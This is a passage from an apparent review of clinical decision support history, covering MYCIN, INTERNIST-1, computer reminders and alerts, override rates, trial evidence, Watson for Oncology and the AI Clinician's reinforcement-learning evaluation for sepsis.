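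Adding up the rules also counts the same evidence twice when the rules overlap. Fever and a high white cell count may both result from one inflammation, but two rules would treat them as separate evidence. Like the Bayes calculation in Leeds, the method required findings to be independent, and in this case there were no patient counts from which to estimate the error when they were not.

The errors may have mattered less in practice than the critics feared. The Stanford group later rounded the certainty factors to a few values and found that the recommended drugs seldom changed. One antibiotic often covers several organisms, so the program could rank the organisms wrongly and still choose a suitable drug. In a later commentary, Wyatt calls MYCIN the first detailed case study of a large rule-based medical system that handled uncertainty. He credits its developers with encouraging many others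 to build expert systems by publishing what they had learned and sharing EMYCIN, a tool for writing new ones.

### The blinded test

In an earlier evaluation, specialists had accepted about 75% of MYCIN's advice. This looked disappointing, but nobody knew how often they would have accepted each other's advice. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues report a fairer test, first published in 1979. They gave summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases, in which the laboratory had not yet identified the organism, to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow (a doctor training in the specialty), a resident and a medical student. They collected these eight people's treatment recommendations, along with MYCIN's and the treatment the patients had actually received.

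Eight specialists from other institutions judged the recommendations without knowing where each came from or that a computer had produced some of them. Each specialist judged all ten cases, so each source of advice received 80 ratings.

| Source of the treatment | Rated acceptable, out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Stanford specialists, highest and lowest | 50 and 34 | 62.5% and 42.5% |
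| Fellow | 48 | 60% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings, so it was about as good as the specialists in this test. Experts often disagreed with one another, rejecting even the best specialist's choices more than a third of the time. MYCIN's choices covered every treatable organism.

These ratings measure concordance, or agreement with chosen experts. They do not show whether patients would have recovered more often. MYCIN also worked from prepared case summaries, whereas on a ward someone would have had to gather the facts.

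MYCIN never entered routine care. A consultation could take half an hour, most of it spent typing in answers, and patients with meningitis need treatment quickly. The program ran on a research computer with no link to the hospital's laboratory results. It covered only a few kinds of infection, so it was useful only to a doctor who already knew roughly what was wrong.

### INTERNIST-1 and the whole of internal medicine

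At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople worked on a much wider field, general internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program that, after 15 person-years of work, covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. It produced diagnoses, and the doctor decided on treatment.

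Each disease had a profile that listed its findings and gave two numbers for each finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding suggested the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, was how often patients with the disease had the finding. Each finding also had an import, from 1 to 5, for how important it was to explain the finding in any patient who had it. Experts set these numbers by judgment because the literature seldom gave actual figures.

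The program converted these ratings to points. A finding that was present and fitted the disease added 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points as its evoking strength rose from 0 to 5. An expected finding that was absent subtracted up to 30 points, depending on its frequency, and a finding that the disease could not explain subtracted up to 40, depending on its import. A disease linked to one already diagnosed received bonus points. The example below scores alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation caused by drinking, in an invented patient. The first four weights come from the program's profile.

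| Finding | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism, present | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin, present | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice, present | evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever, absent | frequency 4 | −15 |
| An unrelated finding, unexplained | import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | −1 |

If a liver biopsy then showed Mallory bodies, a protein deposit with an evoking strength of 3, the total would rise to 19.

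A simple ranking by points fails when a patient has two diseases, because each disease leaves the other's findings unexplained. Miller and colleagues therefore treated two diseases as competing if one explained every finding in the patient that the other explained. Otherwise, the patient might have both.

Suppose a patient has fever, painful urination and jaundice. A kidney infection explains the fever and painful urination, while a bladder infection usually explains only the painful urination. These two diagnoses are competitors, because adding the bladder infection to the kidney infection would explain no further findings. A gallstone blocking the bile duct explains the jaundice and fever but not the painful urination, so it may be present alongside the kidney infection. The program asked for more findings until one competitor was far enough ahead, then repeated the process with the findings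 still unexplained.

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that a medical journal had published with their final diagnoses. The program found 25 of 43 confirmed diagnoses, the hospital's own clinicians found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases for the journal found 35. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. It sometimes attributed findings to the wrong cause, and it could not explain its reasoning.

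### QMR and DXplain

Miller, Myers and Fred Masarie turned INTERNIST-1's knowledge into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for personal computers. The doctor could look up the profile of one disease, ask which diseases might explain two puzzling findings together, or request a full ranked list. Another group, at Massachusetts General Hospital, developed DXplain, which raised family medicine residents' scores in the trial described earlier. DXplain could show which findings counted for and against each disease on its list.

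*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner et al., 1994) compared QMR and DXplain with two other programs, Iliad and Meditel, on 105 difficult cases. The programs listed the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases. On average, a panel of experts considered only 19% to 37% of a program's suggestions relevant, and each program missed more than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had left out but agreed were relevant when they saw them. The programs were therefore poor substitutes for experts, but they could remind experts of diagnoses they had overlooked.

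DXplain is still in use. In 2025, Feldman and colleagues, from the hospital that develops it, compared it with two language models, versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, on 36 cases. With laboratory results included, DXplain listed the correct diagnosis in 72% of cases, ChatGPT in 64% and Gemini in 58%. DXplain's lead over ChatGPT was three cases. Newer language models have since appeared, but the comparison shows that a program built on 1980s methods could still compete with general-purpose language models of the time.

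### The "Greek Oracle"

In 1990 Miller and Masarie criticised how researchers, themselves included, had imagined physicians using these programs. In what they called the "Greek Oracle" model, a physician who cannot solve a case enters the facts, waits while the program works, and receives an answer. MYCIN worked much like this, with the program choosing the questions.

Their main objection, which Greenes also raised, was that the physician knows things about the patient that never reach the computer. A doctor may have noticed that the woman with the urinary infection seems more confused than last week, or that she is vague about when she took her tablets. The physician also has a particular difficulty in mind, such as one laboratory result that does not fit, and may not need a complete diagnosis. Miller and Masarie proposed that the physician steer the program by choosing which tool to use,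 discarding weak suggestions and adding facts, and they had designed QMR to work this way.

A physician who directs the program keeps working on the case and is better placed to notice a bad suggestion than one who only receives the program's conclusion. But directing it takes time, and it works only if the physician realises that help is needed. Hasman describes a study of residents treating fractures who were more than 90% confident in their diagnoses and treatment plans before consulting a computer protocol, but whose diagnoses were right less than 60% of the time. Doctors this confident have little reason to open any program, including one they direct themselves.

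### Why the early proposals stayed out of the clinic

Specialists found MYCIN's treatment proposals about as acceptable as those of other specialists, so poor accuracy on test cases cannot explain why hospitals did not use it. Poor accuracy better explains why hospitals did not use INTERNIST-1, which its developers judged too unreliable, or the Leeds program in Scotland.

All of them depended on someone typing in the patient's details. Hasman concludes that doctors will use such systems on a large scale only when they are part of software that already stores patient data, as the alerts in HELP were.

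Keeping the rules up to date was another obstacle. Bacteria become resistant and new antibiotics appear, so rules that were right in 1979 would have become unsafe within years unless specialists kept revising them. A university could pay for this as research, but no hospital had a budget or department for it.

It was also unclear who would be responsible for a harmful recommendation. The doctor signed the prescription, but specialists elsewhere had written the rules, engineers had combined them, and the doctor might have had no independent way to check the recommended drug. MYCIN's "WHY" command showed the doctor a rule, but few doctors would have had time to read many rules in an emergency.

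## Reminders, alerts and order sets in the patient record, from 1976

Researchers built MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 for cases that puzzle doctors. Many errors in ordinary care are simpler, such as when a doctor forgets a blood test that is due or prescribes a drug without noticing what else the patient takes. From the 1970s, other researchers used computers to catch these errors. Their rules were far simpler than MYCIN's and ran on data already in the hospital's computer.

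### McDonald's reminders

Clement McDonald, a physician in Indianapolis, published the classic early experiment in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (1976). Tang's 1999 commentary, *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, explains how it worked. McDonald turned recommendations from the medical literature into 390 rules. The computer checked each patient's record against them and printed the suggestions that applied, on a separate report and on the form the doctor used during the visit. A suggestion might be to ask about a symptom, order a test, or start or change a treatment. For the 74-year-old woman, the printout might include a reminder that she takes warfarin and has had no clotting test for nine weeks.

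One group of residents received reminders for about two months while another group worked without them, and then the groups swapped. The doctors responded to 51% of the events that called for action when they had reminders, compared with 22% when they did not. Response rates were higher with reminders at every level of training and for all three types of suggestion.

McDonald concluded that the doctors had overlooked things they already meant to do because human attention is limited, and that more education would not change this. This doesn't quite follow from the result, because a reminder to order a test also informs a doctor who never knew that the test was necessary. A second experiment supports his conclusion a little. In McDonald and colleagues' *Physician response to computer reminders* (1980), some reminders came with references to the relevant research, and the researchers kept copies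 of the articles close at hand. The references did not significantly change how often doctors responded, and the doctors did not read the articles. They may have already agreed with the advice, or they may have been too busy to read.

Tang thinks physicians accepted the computer easily because it reminded them of what they already intended to do and did not act as a consultant. It encroached on their authority much less than MYCIN did.

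### HELP and its antibiotic assistant

The HELP system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City collected laboratory results, drug orders and other data in one place, and ran the relevant rules whenever new data arrived. Its developers were still reporting on it three decades after they began work on it (Gardner, Pryor and Warner (1999), in *The HELP hospital information system*).

HELP also offered full treatment proposals. Evans and colleagues (1998), in *A Computer-Assisted Management Program for Antibiotics and Other Antiinfective Agents*, tested a program that recommended a drug and dose for intensive care patients. According to Relias Media's summary, the program drew on the patient's record, X-ray reports, laboratory and microbiology results, allergies and data on how the body clears each drug. It also used the hospital's own running tables of which bacteria resisted which antibiotics. MYCIN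 had no such live data. Doctors in the Salt Lake City unit entered their orders into the computer themselves, so the proposal appeared where they were already working.

The researchers compared 545 patients admitted during the year with the program to 1,136 admitted in the two years before. Because the earlier group was about twice as large, the table gives each result per 100 patients.

| Per 100 patients | Before | With the program |
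|---|---|---|
| Orders for a drug to which the patient had reported an allergy | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Excessive doses | 35.7 | 16.0 |
| Antibiotics that did not match the laboratory's resistance results | 18.1 | 2.2 |
| Adverse events caused by these drugs | 2.5 | 0.7 |

The last row shows an improvement in a patient outcome, which few studies of decision support have found. But the comparison was not randomised, so other changes in the unit may have contributed.

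Doctors did not always follow the program's advice. Of the 398 patients who received antibiotics or similar drugs during that year, 203 (51%) always received the recommended treatment. These patients stayed in hospital for 10.0 days on average, compared with 16.7 days for those whose doctors departed from the advice at least once. The program didn't shorten stays overall, since the two groups together averaged about 13.3 days, compared with 12.9 days for patients before the program. The difference between the groups probably arose because doctors followed the program for straightforward patients and departed from it for complicated ones, who would have stayed longer anyway.

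A similar problem affects the results for the whole hospital. Pestotnik, Classen and colleagues (1996), in *Implementing antibiotic practice guidelines through computer-assisted decision support*, reported that mortality among patients given antibiotics fell from 3.65% in 1988 to 2.65% in 1994. Over the same years, the share of patients given antibiotics rose from 31.8% to 53.1%. The added patients were probably less ill, which would lower the death rate even if the program had no effect. The share of patients who received antibiotics within the two hours before surgery, as the guidelines advised, rose from 40% to 99.1%, which is better evidence that the program had an effect.

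The group's later tools also served clinicians other than the treating doctor. *Use of computer decision support in an antimicrobial stewardship program (ASP)* (Evans, Olson and colleagues, 2015) describes software that helps a specialist team decide which patients' antibiotics to review first. A second clinician then checks the treating doctor's choice of antibiotic.

### Computerised ordering, order sets and defaults

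A warning about a prescription is most useful before the doctor signs it. When doctors wrote orders by hand, a computer could check the drug only after someone had entered the order. Computerised ordering removed this delay by having doctors enter prescriptions and test orders directly.

Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention on Prevention of Serious Medication Errors*, compared the periods before and after a Boston hospital introduced computerized order entry. Serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, which could easily be due to chance. The software of the time did little checking, but it made doctors choose from a menu of drugs with standard doses, which prevents illegible and incomplete orders without any warnings.

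An order set extends this idea to a whole condition. It lists the tests, drugs and nursing instructions that a patient with a condition such as pneumonia usually needs, and some boxes may already be ticked. The doctor unticks what does not suit the patient and signs the rest together. For the 74-year-old woman, a set for urinary infection might include trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole at the normal dose. Like UpToDate's editors, the hospital committee wrote its proposal for a typical patient, but here the doctor can turn it into a prescription with one click.

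Defaults and order sets influence doctors as much through inattention as through persuasion. This helps when the committee that set them chose well and the patient is typical. Slight evidence suggests that doctors who order from a set look less closely at what follows. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers that some patients break down slowly for genetic reasons. Doctors accepted 57% of the warnings that followed an order from a set and 63% of the others. The difference is small and may arise because doctors use order sets for different kinds of patients.

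Software can also make routine changes by itself. Hospitals often replace a patient's usual drug with an equivalent from their own approved list. Sutton and colleagues describe a German hospital where one in five of these substitutions was wrong. A program there could handle 91.6% of 202 cases automatically, without errors. This task has a narrow set of correct answers, unlike choosing a treatment.

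### One rule, written out

The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is dangerous for someone on warfarin because sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, the liver enzyme that clears the more potent form of warfarin. Warfarin then builds up over several days and the blood clots less easily. This raises the INR, a blood test that doctors use to measure how slowly blood clots. Fischer, Juurlink and colleagues (2010), in *Hemorrhage During Warfarin Therapy Associated With Cotrimoxazole and Other Urinary Tract Anti-infective Agents*, studied older people in Ontario who took warfarin. Those hospitalized with bleeding from the stomach or upper bowel had nearly four times the odds of having recently taken this antibiotic, compared with similar patients who had not bled.

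In the style of the Arden Syntax, the common format for such rules, a warning might look like this:

```
evoke:   antibiotic_order;

data:    antibiotic_order := event {new order: trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole};
         warfarin := read last {active order: warfarin};
         inr := read last {laboratory result: INR};

logic:   if exist(warfarin) then conclude true;
         else conclude false;
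         endif;

action:  write "Patient takes warfarin. This antibiotic raises the risk
         of bleeding. Consider another drug, or repeat the INR within
         3 to 5 days. Last INR: " || inr;
```

The "evoke" line triggers the rule only when a doctor orders this antibiotic. The "data" lines fetch what the rule needs from the record. The "logic" lines test whether the patient has an active order for warfarin, and if the conclusion is true, the "action" lines display the message. Each hospital has to rewrite the parts in curly braces to match its own database, because databases can use different names for the same thing, such as "Serum Potassium" and "K+".

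The message would appear for the 74-year-old woman and would be right, but it would not settle which antibiotic to give her. Fischer and colleagues found no significant increase in bleeding with amoxicillin or nitrofurantoin, two obvious alternatives. But amoxicillin is a penicillin and she once had a rash, while nitrofurantoin is a poor choice for people whose kidneys work badly. Separate rules might warn about each drug, but the doctor would still have to weigh the three risks against each other.

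### Why most warnings are false

The rule above fires for every patient on warfarin, including those who have taken the combination safely before and those whose doctor has already arranged an extra INR test. Hospitals have thousands of such rules. Up to 65% of hospital patients are exposed to at least one potentially harmful drug combination, according to Sutton and colleagues, but far fewer are harmed.

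Suppose that 5 of every 10,000 prescriptions would cause serious harm through a drug interaction. A cautious set of rules flags all five, but also 5% of the harmless prescriptions, or about 500. Only 5 of the 505 warnings are right, a positive predictive value of about 1%, and doctors see 100 false warnings for every true one. A narrower set might flag four of the five and 1% of the harmless prescriptions. Doctors would then see about 25 false warnings for every true one, but the rules would miss one harmful prescription.

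The cautious rules are safer on paper, but whether they are safer in use depends on how doctors respond to the warnings. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that do not matter. If doctors with the cautious rules have come to heed only one warning in 20, true or false, the rules prevent on average 0.25 of the five harms. If doctors with the narrower rules still heed half, those rules prevent two. The same problem later arose with learned models that predict sepsis.

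False warnings have several causes. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of one system's warnings were correct about the drugs, but many did not matter for the patient. Other false warnings come from design faults. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert reminding physicians to check a new patient's home medicines, which also appears when a physician opens the medicine list before the pharmacist has finished working on it.

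### How often doctors override, and whether they are right

In the example with cautious rules, a doctor who judged every warning correctly would still override 500 of 505, or 99%, so a high override rate alone doesn't show that doctors are careless.

Real rates come close to this. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy warnings shown to prescribers at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only 9.7% of the warnings concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% of all cases the patient had received it after somebody had recorded the allergy.

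Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of these warnings. This assumes that the patients had tolerated the earlier doses, which the drug records alone cannot establish. Prescribers also seem to override some warnings out of habit rather than judgment. They overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, and the difference would probably be larger if they were reading each one. Physicians at the hospital said informally that they often picked a meaningless reason from the menu, such as the default.

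This makes the recorded reasons hard to trust. Yet the review that identified the four features of successful systems, *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues, 2005), found experimental support for asking clinicians to document why they did not follow a recommendation. The request probably works when it is rare enough for the clinician to stop and think. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of all warnings and recorded no reason for 37.7%.

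Reviewers have to read patients' records to judge whether an alert was overridden appropriately. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) collected 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such reviews. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers judged 63.4% to 100% of allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% of overrides for drug interactions. For warnings about doses in kidney disease, they judged 12% of overrides appropriate in one study and 87.5% in another. The results vary partly because hospitals' rules differ and partly because each study wrote its own criteria. Five of the studies also looked at injuries from drugs and found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

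Removing unimportant warnings helps, but doctors still override some that matter. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, which had already screened out warnings about many minor drug interactions. Doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 warnings that remained. Reviewers checked 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The rest left patients at greater risk of problems such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. Clinicians who overrode less often may have done better.

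Doctors accept warnings even more often when the warnings are rare and specific to the patient. Over five years, they accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 warnings about painkillers based on patients' genes, or 63%. Emergency doctors accepted 96%, and doctors in family and internal medicine accepted 48%. Doctors accepted only 40% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, perhaps because they saw that nothing bad had happened.

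A hospital can also make a warning impossible to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that at one specialist hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings 54.2%, and reminders 1.0%. These figures partly reflect which problems the pharmacists assigned to each severity level. A mandatory stop takes the decision away from the doctor, so it suits only drug combinations that hardly any patient should receive. It would not suit the woman's antibiotic, because some patients on warfarin need it and can take it with close monitoring.

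### What the trials found

Three large reviews cover the trials of these systems before language models.

| Review | Trials | Process outcomes | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2005 | 100 | improved in 62 of 97 trials | improved in 7 of 52 trials |
| Kawamoto and colleagues, 2005 | 70 | improved in nearly 70% of trials | – |
| Kwan and colleagues, 2020 | 122 | 5.8 percentage points more patients received the recommended care | no significant improvement in 30 trials |

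In *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005) counted a trial as a success if at least half of its measured outcomes improved significantly. Reminder systems succeeded most often, in 16 of 21 trials, and diagnostic systems least often, in 4 of 10. This difference supports McDonald's change of aim. Systems that prompted users automatically succeeded in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems that users had to start themselves.

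The whole literature should be read with caution, because in the same review 74% of trials succeeded when the software's developers were among the study's authors, compared with 28% when they were not. Developers may have run their systems better and adapted them to their own hospitals, or they may have been more inclined to find and publish a benefit. Either way, a hospital that buys the software should expect less benefit. Only 13% of trials measured the effect on clinicians' work, and more than half of the systems in those trials took more time and effort than paper.

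Kawamoto and colleagues and Garg and colleagues both found that about two thirds of systems changed what clinicians did, but these counts don't show how large the benefits were. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020) measured the size of the change in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, using trials with more than 1.2 million patients. For every 100 patients, about six more received the care the system recommended, though results varied widely between trials. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, the share of patients who reached targets such as a healthy blood pressure rose by a median of 0.3 percentage points. In an editorial, Sarkar and a colleague called this performance disappointing.

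Reminders can improve care without a measurable benefit to patients, partly because most people who get a recommended treatment would have had the same outcome without it. Suppose a drug prevents one stroke for every 100 people who take it, and a reminder gets it to six more patients in every 100. The reminder then prevents one stroke for about every 1,700 patients, an effect that most trials are far too small to detect. The lack of a measured benefit therefore doesn't prove that there was none, but it does mean that any average benefit is likely to be small.

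A recent American trial found that alerts with treatment orders attached had a real but modest effect on blood pressure. The trial included 2,026 patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure, whose doctors received either these alerts or the usual tools. Systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two readings, fell by 14.6 points with the alerts and 11.7 without them. But HCPLive reports that about the same share of patients in each group got their blood pressure under control.

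### The kidney disease trial in Beijing

Small benefits in rich countries might mean that care there was already good. Zheng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support for Chronic Kidney Disease in Primary Care*, tested a system where there was more room for improvement. They enrolled 3,390 patients with chronic kidney disease at 30 primary care centres in Beijing, then randomly assigned 15 of the centres to use the software. Kidney specialists trained the doctors at all 30. The software showed pop-up warnings about missing diagnoses, unsuitable drugs and severe complications, but doctors had to click to see its advice on starting drugs that protect the kidneys.

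| Share of patients, before and after six months | Training and software | Training only |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease diagnosis recorded | 59.8% to 81.2% | 48.6% to 76.5% |
| Taking a blood pressure drug that protects the kidneys | 46.0% to 61.3% | 44.2% to 59.7% |
| Taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, a newer protective drug | 15.2% to 24.3% | 13.8% to 22.1% |
| Cholesterol on target | 55.7% to 82.6% | 55.7% to 81.6% |
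| Blood pressure on target | 49.9% to 49.0% | 45.9% to 48.6% |

Both groups improved on most measures, and the software added no significant further improvement. For the blood pressure drugs, the upper limit of the confidence interval is an extra gain of about 4.6 percentage points, slightly less than the average effect in Kwan's review. Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvements to the training. This is plausible, since the improvements were faster than from 2018 to 2022, but the trial cannot confirm it because both groups received the training.

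Doctors rarely opened the advice that required a click. The system recorded 735 clicks in six months, for more than 1,700 patients who returned. In interviews, the doctors said they trusted the software and valued its safety warnings most. They hesitated to start protective drugs in a short visit because the benefit is years away, while blood pressure or kidney function can fall soon. They had noticed the problem and often knew what the guideline recommended, so a reminder could not remove their hesitation. McDonald's explanation fits forgotten tests better than it fits decisions like these.

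The pop-up warnings may have had more effect. Among patients with moderately to severely reduced kidney function, 16.3% in the software group took metformin, a diabetes drug that can become dangerous for them, compared with 24.2% in the other group. Use of painkillers that harm the kidneys was also lower (5.2% compared with 8.3%). Zheng and colleagues treat this as a success for interruptive alerts, but they do not report how many patients were taking these drugs at the start, so the groups may already have differed. The six-month results were also an interim analysis, and the team has dropped its plan for a three-year follow-up.

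### Whose plan goes ahead

With most alerts, the clinician writes the plan and the software displays a warning if part of it breaks a rule. But in 91% of the trials that Garg and colleagues reviewed, the software proposed new orders, and in the rest it flagged problems with existing ones. Many of the proposals were single items, such as a vaccination or an eye examination for a patient with diabetes, and the doctor still wrote the overall plan. The antibiotic assistant in Salt Lake City was an exception because it recommended the treatment itself.

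The difference matters most when the doctor is busy or tired. If the woman's doctor clicks past the warfarin warning without reading it, she gets the antibiotic the doctor had already chosen, as she would have without the software. If the doctor signs a proposed treatment without reading it, she gets the program's choice, including any mistake in it. Warnings can also do harm. For example, a wrongly recorded penicillin allergy can lead a doctor to choose a less effective drug. But by the time a warning appears, the doctor has examined the patient and chosen a treatment, and can compare the warning with that choice. A language-model tool in Kenyan clinics has since revived this format, in which the software responds to the doctor's decision.

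## Watson for Oncology and models learned from patient records, 2011 to 2022

During the 2010s, developers built more decision support systems that learned from examples. A doctor who doubts the warning about warfarin can read the rule behind it, but a learned model may combine dozens of measurements using weights that no specialist chose. The Leeds program had also learned from past patients, but it used a table of counts that anyone could check.

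Without a rule to check, doctors have to judge such a model by how well it has performed. To measure this, researchers mostly counted how often the program agreed with experts for cancer treatment, mostly analysed hospital records for sepsis, and ran randomised trials for insulin.

### Watson for Oncology

In 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* IBM then developed Watson for Oncology with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The program drew on guidelines and journal articles, but the specialists taught it how to choose between treatments, largely with cases they had made up. It therefore learned the hospital's preferences rather than which treatments had worked for real patients.

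For each patient, the program sorted the possible treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*). Most studies compared this list with the choice of a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to agree on each patient's treatment. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients and counted agreement when the board's choice fell into either of the top two categories. This rule is generous, because a program that lists more treatments for consideration will agree with the board more often.

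*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from several countries. The Thai figures come from one project with 590 cases, some reviewed retrospectively and some as they arose.

| Cancer | India | Thailand, past cases | Thailand, new cases | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% | 70% | 72% | 79% |
| Lung | 96% | 93% | 87% | 97% |
| Colon | 81% | 90% | 95% | – |
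| Rectal | 93% | 94% | 76% | – |
| Stomach | – | 82% | 71% | – |
| Ovarian | – | 79% | 63% | – |

Agreement varied by stage even within one cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement across 250 patients with bowel cancer in Shanghai, with 94% for stage III rectal cancer and 72% for stage II.

The program and a board could disagree without either being wrong by its own standards. In the Chinese review, the main reason was cost, and a board that rejects a drug its patient cannot afford may be making the right decision for that patient. In Thailand, the reason was often that regional guidelines differed.

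Even very high concordance does not show whether a program benefits patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients have a cancer with one standard treatment, on which the program and the board agree. In the 20 harder cases they agree on ten, so concordance is 90%. Following the program in the ten disputed cases would help eight patients and harm two if it is right in eight of them, but would help two and harm eight if it is right in only two, and concordance would be 90% in both situations. A program that reached 100% would never change a patient's treatment, so it could save the board time but could not improve the board's decisions.

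IBM took part in some of this research. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) had several IBM employees among its authors, as well as Edward Shortliffe, who had built MYCIN. Trials of earlier systems had succeeded far more often when the systems' developers took part.

In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson for Oncology. In one example, the program suggested bevacizumab, a drug that can cause serious bleeding, for a man with lung cancer who was already bleeding severely. Memorial Sloan Kettering said this was a test case and no real patient had received the treatment. A tumour board would probably have caught this mistake, since the drug's danger was well known. IBM has since withdrawn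 the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health data business to an investment firm.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, developed mainly at Imperial College London, learned from what happened to patients, not from specialists' opinions as Watson for Oncology did. It covered intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), two treatments for sepsis whose best doses doctors dispute.

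In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which series of actions leads to the best final result. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, which would have endangered patients, so their program, the AI Clinician, learned from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital.

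The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. A grouping program sorted similar combinations of 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, into 750 states. The actions were the 25 possible combinations of five dose levels for each of the two treatments. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no rewards for earlier steps.

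From the records, the program counted how often each action led from one state to another. It could then work backwards from survival and death to give every state and action a value:

value of an action = the sum, over all possible next states, of probability × (reward + 0.99 × value of that state)

For example, suppose patients in one state can receive either a lot of fluid or a little. After a lot, half move to a stable state valued at 80 and half to a worse state valued at 20, so the action's value is 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20) = 49.5. After a little, 70% move to the stable state and 30% to the worse one, so the value is 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20), or about 61. The program therefore recommends a little fluid. But if doctors gave a lot of fluid mainly to patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show, the lower value reflects their illness rather than the fluid.

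The researchers tested the program on records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. They estimated the value of its recommendations at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual decisions. On average, it recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it would have given patients vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) cites an estimate that models of this kind could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%, which would be a very large effect for decision support.

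### How to judge a treatment nobody has given

The figure of 84.5 was an estimate, because nobody had treated a patient on the AI Clinician's advice. The researchers used importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done. For each decision, they divided the probability that the program would make it by the probability that doctors would. They then multiplied these ratios over the whole stay to get the patient's weight in the average.

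Suppose the program recommends one action at each decision and doctors choose that action half the time. After three decisions, one patient in eight has received the recommended treatment every time. This patient gets a weight of 8 and the other seven get zero. After 13 decisions, one patient in 8,192 has a nonzero weight.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed this effect in real patient data in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. The team, which included three of the AI Clinician's developers, trained a similar program on sepsis patients from the same Boston database and tested it on 3,855 of them. On average, only 25 patients counted towards the estimate. These patients were also atypical, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for patients overall.

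One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above both the doctors' decisions and the program's. The only patients whose care matched that policy had needed neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

Komorowski and colleagues' second piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues graphed this relationship for their own program and found the same pattern. They found it again when they replaced the program's recommendations with random doses, and with no treatment at all. Doctors give high doses to the sickest patients, so patients whose doses are far from almost any modest recommendation are more likely to die.

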